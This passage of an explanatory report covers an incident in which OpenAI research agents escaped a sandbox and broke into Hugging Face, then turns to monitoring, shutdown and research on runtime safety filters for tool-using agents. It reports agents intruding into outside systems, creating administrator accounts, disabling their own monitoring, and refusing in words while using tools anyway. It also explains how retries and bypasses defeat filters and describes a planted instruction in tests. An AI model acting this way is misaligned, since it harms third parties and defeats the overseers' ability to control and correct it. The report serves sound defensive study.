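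| July 8 | Agents reached the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public the next day |

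Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The Decoder reported that the company had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

The June alarm was correct and staff reviewed it in time, but they did not recognize how serious it was, partly because information had not reached them. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what it meant. Patriot crews had similarly lacked test results showing that their software misclassified aircraft.

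In the July 5 repair, staff also treated the problem as a fault in the service. They closed the weaknesses they had found, but agents found another within about a day of the restart. Unlike an ordinary fault, a persistent agent may look for a new route after a repair.

### What nobody was monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. According to the technical report, they focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research work such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes slightly broader monitoring that included the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, but acknowledges that OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools.

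OpenAI had chosen the activities it considered riskiest. But a test that asks models to attack software with the usual safeguards off is also risky, even if it uses little of the company's computing. Measuring coverage as a share of all activity can hide such a gap. If a monitor covers 95% of activity and catches 99% of the harmful actions there, but half of all harmful actions occur in the other 5%, it catches only 49.5% of the total.

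OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested auto-review, a mode of its coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

These results suggest that poor coverage was a bigger problem than poor detection. But they are easier to achieve in hindsight, since OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behavior after studying the incident. No outsider has confirmed the results. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior without taking payment, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how effective its safeguards were. In separate red-teaming, they found gaps in the system that OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal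 agents.

### From alarm to stop

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible on July 25. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family, which was little used. By then it had also stopped using frontier models that could run code or use tools that reached the internet in its research clusters, as a temporary measure. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi.

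The monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer has several stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, much like the probes in misuse filters, and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Since August, it has also covered all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

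OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default. In June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it, as a Patriot launch in automatic mode went ahead unless an operator objected. The new rule makes sense when a missed attack costs far more than a needless pause. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping, it is worth stopping when

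p·H > C.

If stopping a test costs $50,000 and a break-in would cost $50 million, staff should stop the test when the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%, even though there would usually be no attack.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that connects every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But the alert and the decision can take an hour. The agents at Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. At that pace, they would complete about 290 actions during an hour of alert and decision, and about three more during the 35 seconds before the halt. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

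If Control Room itself fails, the models stop. The F-16's collision avoidance system instead becomes inactive when a supporting part fails, because a mistaken maneuver could kill the pilot. Research models can usually stop without physical danger, so OpenAI can take the more cautious approach, but a Control Room outage could interrupt a lot of work.

Problems continued despite the new measures. *Did OpenAI lose control?* (Ruiz) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had paused training a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine tasks (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

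### Safeguards from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When staff start using a model internally, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). For customers, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and large-scale misbehavior.

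OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

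OpenAI's safeguards act at different times:

| Safeguard | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Before the action takes effect | The action fails |
| Misuse filters for customers | Before a dangerous request reaches the model | OpenAI blocks the request |
| Auto-review in Codex | Before a risky action runs | A second model blocks the action or asks the user |
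| Internet detection in training | Once a model has made contact | The job stops |
| Whole-session monitor | During the session | The session pauses and the user decides |
| Alerts to on-call staff | Up to an hour after the system surfaces a concern | Staff investigate or pause the work |
| Review of past conversations | After the conversation | OpenAI looks for problems to fix |

Only the sandbox, the misuse filters and auto-review are fully inline. Internet detection and the session monitor can't undo the action that triggered them but can prevent the next one. Preventing the next action is enough if harm takes many steps, as it did at Hugging Face, but it is too late if a single upload reveals a secret.

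OpenAI also has a procedure for making incidents public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case for review and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably have no fixed deadline.

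The procedure is voluntary. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their strongest models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires developers to report serious events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so a similar incident might be exempt from reporting.

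### How OpenAI checks its monitors and tests

Besides replaying failures, OpenAI uses models to search past conversations for misbehavior that nobody thought to test for (Sheahan 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). The search covers only conversations from people whose settings allow it. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user becomes unhappier, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior.

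One user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the request was ambiguous. Without asking for clarification, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows and made no backup. The user ran it and lost all the data. The code ran as designed, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

This search works only when a user is unhappy. An agent that finishes a task by breaking into a third party's system might please its user, and the ExploitGym tests had no user. OpenAI therefore also needs monitors that examine agents' actions.

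OpenAI tested its reviewing models on a mix of real conversations and conversations written by human testers. It reports a score that combines recall (the share of real problems that a reviewer finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real). GPT-5 scored better than o3, and o3 better than the older o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to those of human experts.

Problem conversations made up a larger share of the test than of ordinary traffic, so precision would be lower in use. For example, if a reviewer finds 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, 94% of its flags would be correct when half of all conversations contain a problem, but only 14% would be when 1% do.

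Alignment tests have other weaknesses. OpenAI measures how often its models comply with the Model Spec, and reports 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover many behaviors, from honesty to tone, so they are a poor measure of how often an agent will attack a system it shouldn't touch. Results can also depend heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the ExploitGym task fell to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for Codex. A reassuring result from Codex would therefore have been weak evidence of how the models would behave in the research environment.

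A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried to train models not to pursue hidden goals, but found signs that the models recognized the tests, which made the apparent improvement harder to trust. OpenAI has since tried to make its tests more realistic. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model before its release. For coding agents, it simulates the results of their actions instead of letting them act on live systems. OpenAI found that this improved its forecasts of misbehavior and made models less likely to recognize the test. But conversations with older models can't include the tasks that people will first attempt with a more capable one.

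OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* nonetheless argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, much like the Pentagon's assurance cases. OpenAI considers aviation's level of rigor hard to reach because each advance in capability brings behavior that is difficult to predict.

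### When stopping an agent does harm

An agent may already have changed something by the time a monitor stops it, whereas a chatbot that refuses a question changes nothing. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in 40 files of a program, and a monitor halts it after 25. The program worked before the agent started and would have worked after it finished, but now it doesn't run. Halting is a safe fallback only if it is harmless at every point where the monitor might stop the agent. Developers can arrange this for code by having the agent edit a copy that replaces the original only when the work is complete, but they can't do the same for an agent that has already sent half of a batch of emails.

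Halted agents can also leave behind things that other agents later use. After stopping the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 19, before the shutdown, agents in a separate run found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the shared service. The fallback therefore has to include cleanup, for which staff need records of what the agents changed.

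Some actions cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Fried and Sabin report other incidents in which models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Deleting such a file does not remove copies that others have already made. Agents most need inline approval before publishing, sending or permanently deleting something.

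Requiring approval also makes a long-running agent less useful, because such an agent is useful mainly when nobody has to watch it. If an agent would take 1,000 actions overnight and needs approval for 1% of them, it has to stop ten times, and the first request may wait until morning. OpenAI said the first version of its session monitor was deliberately conservative and that it had since been tuning the monitor to interrupt less.

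Pausing access to a model affects everyone who relies on it, not only the user of a single session. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz said that taking down the long-running model, which staff loved, slowed the company's own research. In August, many Astra workloads had yet to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first because the pause had stopped some of that too.

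Pausing only the sessions that misbehaved is not always enough. If one F-16 pilot blacks out, the Air Force has no reason to ground the others, but every copy of a model has the same learned tendencies. Serious misbehavior in one session is therefore evidence about the other sessions, especially if other users give the model similar tasks and tools. Suppose staff are running 2,000 sessions and a monitor has paused 20. Stopping only those 20 is reasonable if the cause is a badly written task, but not if it is the model's persistence, because the other 1,980 sessions then carry the same risk.

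Developers can make a broad pause less disruptive by returning users to an earlier model, as in the Simplex design. OpenAI lists rolling back among the responses it wants available. Its earlier models were safer in one respect, because they tended to give up when they reached the sandbox's limits, but they would also fail to finish some of the long tasks that staff wanted the new model for.

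## Safety filters with guarantees for tool-using agents

A Simplex monitor has a proof that it works regardless of what the controller does, but OpenAI's session monitor has no proof of this kind. In 2026, several research groups tried to build filters with such a guarantee for language-model agents. A filter here combines a monitor that checks each proposed action with a switch that blocks the bad ones.

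Developers replace their models every few months. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine when a safety guarantee depends only on the filter, so that the argument for it still holds after a developer replaces the model. They prove theorems but report no experiments. The theorems apply to any system that proposes actions, from a robot's learned controller to a language model that plans.

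### Why retries defeat a good filter

The obvious way to build a filter is to test each proposed action separately. Suppose the test lets a bad action through with probability 0.05. If the agent gives up after one refusal, the risk is 5%. But agents usually try something else. If the filter's errors on different proposals are independent, it blocks all of k bad proposals with probability 0.95^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

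1 − 0.95^k.

That is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Even an agent that is not hostile might, if it needs disk space, propose deleting one folder after another until the filter accepts one. The same thing happens when a program generates 50 candidate actions and runs the first one that passes.

The risk from retrying depends on how the filter's errors are related. If a single cause makes the filter accept either all of the bad proposals or none, retrying leaves the risk at 5%. If the errors never coincide, the risks add up to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A developer who doesn't know which case applies has to plan for the worst one.

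A stricter test helps only if the number of tries is limited. To keep the total risk at 5% over 50 tries, regardless of how the errors are related, the filter could miss at most 0.1% of bad proposals.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues reverse the order, so that the filter uses the available information about the situation to determine which actions are permitted before it checks any proposal. The developer then has to show that no permitted action could break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to work.

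Suppose that 95% of the time, the filter's set of permitted actions contains no bad ones. The agent can then pick any action in the set, after any number of refusals, and do no harm. The other 5% of the time, the set contains at least one bad action and the worst possible agent picks it, so the worst-case risk at that step is exactly 5%. Wan and colleagues prove this even for agents that know the set, know more about the situation than the filter does, and plan over many steps. They also prove that a filter can limit the risk of bad actions for every possible agent only if it limits the chance that the set contains a bad action.

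Requiring the set of accepted actions to contain no bad ones is a demanding standard. If a filter tests 50 bad actions independently and wrongly accepts each with probability 0.05, it keeps all of them out only 8% of the time. Treating the accepted actions as a set makes the developer measure the error that matters, which is the chance of accepting at least one bad action, but it does not improve the filter.

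The guarantee also needs a no-bypass rule: every action must come from the permitted set, or else the fallback takes over, and the model must have no other way to act. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox broke this rule, and a filter on their approved tools would not have checked what they did outside. A shortcut in the filter can also break the rule. For example, if the filter skips its check whenever the model reports high confidence, a hostile model will always report high confidence and so avoid every check. The filter can safely use the model's suggestions to remove actions from the permitted set, since a smaller set cannot add risk.

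With these rules in place, the risk over a task of T steps has a simple bound:

chance of harm ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the filter's picture of the situation is wrong at some point in the task. Each ε is the chance that the filter works out the permitted set incorrectly from that picture at that step. The last term, η, is the chance that the engineers' original safety argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as designed.

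Suppose Γ is 1%, η is 0.1% and each ε is 0.01%. The bound is then 2.1% for a task of 100 steps and 11.1% for one of 1,000, if Γ covers the whole task in both cases. A filter that asks a language model to judge each action adds an ε to the bound at every step. If the filter instead applies a fixed rule that engineers have verified, every ε is zero and the bound stays at 1.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed rule, which leaves all the statistical uncertainty in the estimate of the situation.

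Γ has to simultaneously cover everything the filter relies on. If the filter relies on 13 independent measurements and each is right 95% of the time, all 13 are right only 51% of the time. The original Simplex design needs only η from these terms, because it assumes that the state is known and that the controller makes one proposal per step.

The theory covers one filter on one channel to the outside world, but an agent may have several channels, such as a browser, a command line and an email account. Wan and colleagues note that the risk calculation would have to be redone for several filters on different channels.

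### When safe and harmful situations look alike

A filter may lack the information it needs to recognize a harmful action. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of an agent that needs to free up storage and finds a backup folder named "active". The agent takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which were the database's only live restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. A filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish this deletion from a routine cleanup.

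Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such cases. Let a be the chance that the filter permits the action when it is harmful, b the chance that it blocks the action when it is safe, and d a measure of how different the two situations look to the filter. If they look identical, d is 0, and if the filter can always tell them apart, d is 1. Then

a + b + d ≥ 1.

The filter decides using only its observations, so its chance of permitting the action can differ by at most d between the two situations. That chance is 1 − b when the action is safe and a when it is harmful, so 1 − b − a cannot exceed d.

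If safe and harmful deletions look identical to the filter, and it may permit at most 1% of the harmful ones, it has to block at least 99% of the safe ones. Checking the age of the files might raise d to 0.5, but the filter would still have to block 49% of safe deletions. To permit 95% of safe deletions and only 1% of harmful ones, it needs a d of at least 0.94. Checking whether another copy exists might achieve that, but repeating an uninformative check does not help.

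The system can stay safe in three ways without telling the situations apart. Engineers can rule out the harmful situation in advance, for instance by limiting the agent to folders that have copies elsewhere. The filter can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving the folder to a place where staff can restore it. Or the filter can block everything and start the fallback.

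The same limit applies to misuse filters when a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same words. Verifying customers helps because it gives the filter another observation.

### A certificate built from logs

Wan and colleagues do not specify how engineers would work out the permitted set for a software agent. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) work out such a set for simple environments, using records of what earlier agents did.

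They first replace the agent's transcript, which can grow without limit, with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write, whether it is in a protected folder and whether an irreversible call has already run. Each combination of answers is a state. The agent's actions are a fixed list of tool-call types, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

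The method depends on four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on anything else in the transcript.
- Harm cannot be undone.
- HALT is always available and always safe.
- The environment responds the same way whichever model makes the call.

If engineers knew the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, they could compute the worst-case risk directly. Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of harm that any model can cause in k more steps from state s. V₀(s) is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 otherwise, and after that

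V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′).

The formula assumes that at every step the model picks the permitted action most likely to end in harm, so the guarantee holds for every model. Suppose each write in a certain state has a 1% chance of irreversible damage and otherwise changes nothing. A model that writes once runs a 1% risk, but the worst model writes at all ten steps of a ten-step task, for a risk of 9.6%. If the operator will accept only 5%, the filter has to forbid writing in that state, even for a model that would write only once.

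In practice the probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and add a margin for error. An agent's choices depend on how its earlier actions turned out. For example, it may stop using a tool after the first failure, so the number of uses is itself related to the results. To avoid bias, the engineers decide before looking at the logs how many outcomes they will use for each combination of state and action, and take exactly the first n. They also list every state that each action could lead to. The total error they allow in the estimated probabilities is

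√((2/n) · ln((2^m − 2) · R/δ)),

where m is the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations and δ the accepted chance that the logs mislead. With two outcomes, 100 combinations, δ = 5% and n = 4,000, the allowance is 0.064. Half of that can shift from the harmless outcome to the harmful one, so if the logs show harm in 1% of uses, the calculation assumes up to 4.2%. Four times as much data would halve the margin.

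If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, the calculation uses the worst outcome on the engineers' list. The logs therefore need to cover normal work well enough for the filter to permit it, but they don't need to contain any accidents.

The program that builds the filter starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes one action from one state at a time. It prioritizes removals that greatly reduce risk and interfere little with the task, and it stops when the worst-case risk is within the operator's budget. The program can always meet the budget because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk, but such a filter is useless.

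Under the resulting certificate, any model acting through the filter has at most the chosen chance of causing harm during the task. This limit holds with 95% confidence, which allows for the chance that the logs are misleading. The filter fixes the permitted actions for each state before the model proposes anything, so retries add no risk. A developer can replace the model without collecting new logs.

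### Tests of the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested their filter on a seven-by-seven grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could compute the true risk. Moves did not go as intended 16% of the time, and without a filter the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block within 16 steps. They built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 10%. Its certificate put the risk at no more than 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit. The certificate was cautious, however, and the first filter forbade about half of all moves.

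The second test used a simulated file system, where the agent's task was to get confirmation and then change a production file. The agent could do harm by giving itself access to the production folder before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took either harmful route. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact estimated the risk as zero, and an adversary caused harm every time with that filter in place. With Baheri and Wei's filter, the adversary never caused harm, although the filter forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

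They then put three open-weight language models behind the same filter, without rebuilding it. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each ran 150 episodes at each of two settings for randomness. In 39 of the 150, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. At the setting without randomness, the results were:

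| Model | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate because of the retries. The model tended to change its permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked that step, the model went back and asked. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden step until the filter halted it, so the filter made it safe without making it more competent.

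None of the 1,050 episodes behind the filter, including those with the scripted agent, ended in harm. By the 3/n rule, the average rate of harm is below about 0.3%, but that average includes many episodes that would have been harmless without the filter. The 7-billion-parameter model did harm only when attacked, and 39 attacked episodes without harm show only that its failure rate under attack is below about 8%. The mathematical certificate is much stronger than these tests, provided its assumptions hold.

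The no-bypass rule was easy to satisfy in this environment because each model could reply only with the name of one tool from a short list. It would be harder to satisfy for a coding agent, which can write any command. A more capable model would not weaken the certificate while the rule holds, but it would be more likely to find a way around the filter.

The weakest assumption is that the listed facts capture everything relevant. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one, and found no sign that it did. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. Such a test can reveal that a list of facts is inadequate but can't prove that it is complete. Small gaps also add up. If the rest of the transcript can shift the outcome probabilities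 by half a percentage point at each step, the bound rises by five points over ten steps, which is all the risk the file-system test allows.

### Harm without an agreed boundary

Much of the harm an agent can do with text or code has no definition as clear as that of an F-16 hitting the ground. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates this with an office assistant that has three rules. It must not send a recipient more than a set amount of money per day, send anything after the user withdraws permission, or email personal information to people outside an approved list. A program can enforce the first two by keeping a running total and recording when permission is withdrawn. The third requires someone or something to judge what counts as personal information, and those judgments will sometimes be wrong.

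Ray also proves that some clearly stated rules cannot be enforced by any such filter, such as "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the filter cannot determine whether the confirmation will come. If it permits the payment, it may never be able to correct the violation, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied. A filter can enforce "Never pay without prior confirmation" because it can check for the confirmation before allowing the payment.

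When a safety filter has to rely on a fallible judge, a guarantee may remove most of the agent's usefulness. Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated safety models as judges of short instructions. When their thresholds were calibrated to miss at most 5% of harmful instructions, every judge blocked everything. This is because the half of Ray's 35 harmful examples used for calibration was too few to certify a 5% miss rate by this method, even for a perfect judge. At a 10% target, the judge built on Google's Gemma 2 9B still blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

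The margin for error that aircraft monitors use is also hard to define for language. Engineers can require a jet to clear the ground by 100 feet, but *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has an adequate measure of distance between meanings. Two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that no formal language exists for writing rules about natural-language text that a program can always decide.

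Some designers therefore aim for less than a guarantee. He and Yu have a panel of different AI models vote on each change an agent proposes to a company's cloud systems, and state that their objective "is not to prove absolute semantic safety". In their tests, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. Those figures exclude the scenarios the team classed as ambiguous, which are the ones this objection is about. Panel members that share training data can also make the same mistake.

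Many of the rules that matter to businesses are precise. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and found that 85% never state a requirement that anyone could verify. Some give no rules, and others say only that the agent should refuse anything "unsafe". But in three tests that do state requirements, for airline, car and medical assistants, fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements. Nearly all of those needed only a simple check, such as confirming, before the agent cancels a flight, that no part of it has been flown. Enforcing the rules this way did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

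Developers can also guarantee properties that don't depend on what a text means. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof about which data can influence which results. Such a proof could help ensure that text on a web page never affects who receives a confidential file, without anyone having to decide whether the text is malicious.

These replies work best for agents with a narrow job and few tools. Hong and colleagues found verifiable requirements only in tests of such agents. For the remaining 26% of requirements, and for most of what a general-purpose agent does, developers still have to rely on a judge that can be wrong.

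### When the environment changes

An agent's surroundings change over time, unlike the physics of a dive. Suppose a company connects a shared folder to its public website. Writing a file to that folder used to be harmless, but now it publishes the file. If the filter's list of facts doesn't include the new connection, the filter will keep relying on logs from before the change. Baheri and Wei accept that their certificate is valid only while the environment, tools, permissions, list of facts and definition of harm stay the same.

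A company can handle its own changes to tools by treating each modified tool as new. The filter then has no data on that tool and blocks it wherever it might do harm, until the company has collected new logs. This doesn't work for outside websites, which change without notice.

Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that a guarantee can survive a change of model. In their design, separate layers check an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements, and each layer has an estimated probability of success. They say that developers have to estimate these probabilities again whenever the model changes. They disagree with Baheri and Wei less than it seems, because they estimate how often a system with a particular model behaves safely, whereas Baheri and Wei assume the worst model. That assumption makes Baheri and Wei's bound more durable, but it also means the filter has to block more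 actions.

An agent's behavior can also change when a filter blocks it. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a filter that used a small language model as its judge. The filter cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the task completion rate fell from 25% to 18%. Across 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and five succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that logs of an unfiltered agent cannot show how well a filter will work, because blocking an action can change what the agent does next. A worst-case certificate avoids this problem because it covers every way the agent might respond.

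### Blocking without a verified fallback

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have verified. In physical systems that use large AI models, such as drones and self-driving cars, the fallback can be a conventional controller. The design in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a verified safe controller for this reason. But no simple conventional program can finish an arbitrary office task safely.

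Baheri and Wei's fallback is HALT, and their proof assumes that halting is always safe. OpenAI's experience with paused agents suggests that this can be false when work is half finished. Some tasks allow a better fallback. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses battery faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. If the risk is too high, its supervisor program can order a vehicle to run at reduced power, which is easy to reverse. If the evidence conflicts or a check fails, the supervisor takes no action and calls a person.

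He, Desai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soteria* that existing monitors can block a bad tool call but offer no verified way to continue. Their system makes the agent write a plan before it uses any tool. Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs about code, then checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. If an airline agent's plan cancels a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown, Dafny rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it. During the task, a monitor checks each call, and when it blocks one, the agent can look up the remaining permitted steps in the plan.

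On 207 tasks with four language models, the system followed the rules 100% of the time, compared with at most 93% for the alternatives. Its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The perfect compliance score is less impressive than it seems, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the same rules used to compute the score. A language model drafts these rules and people check and complete them, so a harm they overlook would not count as a violation. The higher success rate is stronger evidence, because blocking calls does not automatically raise it.

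The plan is still weaker than an F-16's pull-up. If the verifier cannot approve the whole plan after several attempts, the system uses the best partly verified version. If the monitor blocks a call and the plan contains no other route, the agent must decide what to do by itself. The monitor continues to check the agent's calls, but nothing guarantees that a good option remains.

Other teams that borrow from Simplex acknowledge that their systems lack its formal guarantees. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) evaluate the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. They use an independent program to check each proposed action, but write that their framework "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of verified runtime assurance. It tests advice before anyone uses it and has no fallback to switch to. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift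 in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) propose a supervision layer modeled on Simplex that can stop an agent. They call adapting such ideas to language models an open question and leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Harm spread over harmless steps

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) concludes that protection should cover the full record of calls and results, because a single call may look harmless even when the sequence is harmful. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests agents on harmful tasks broken into steps that look legitimate. The model Qwen3-Coder, running in the coding tool Claude Code, carried out 74% of these tasks.

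An agent can take harmful actions even when the harmful task isn't disguised. Yu and colleagues asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four refused in words but then used their tools anyway, in some cases reading the database and writing code to remove the record. The supervision layer the team proposes would have flagged every such case before the first change to a file. But the team tested this only by replaying recordings, so it doesn't know what the agents would have done after being stopped.

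A filter can catch a harmful sequence of actions if it keeps track of the relevant earlier ones. In the file-system test, deleting a file outside the production folder counted as harm only if the agent later sent data out. The filter recorded the deletion, so it could treat sending data differently from then on. Ray's payment rule similarly keeps a running total, which stops an agent from splitting a forbidden $10,000 transfer into a hundred transfers of $100. Soteria's rules also refer to earlier calls in the sequence.

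In each of these cases the designers had thought of the dangerous combination in advance. They cannot cover the combinations they missed by recording every fact, because each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Twenty facts give about a million states, and with five tools there are about five million state-action pairs. Many of these pairs would never occur, but the filter needs thousands of logged uses of each one that matters. Where it has too little data, it has to assume the worst and block the action.
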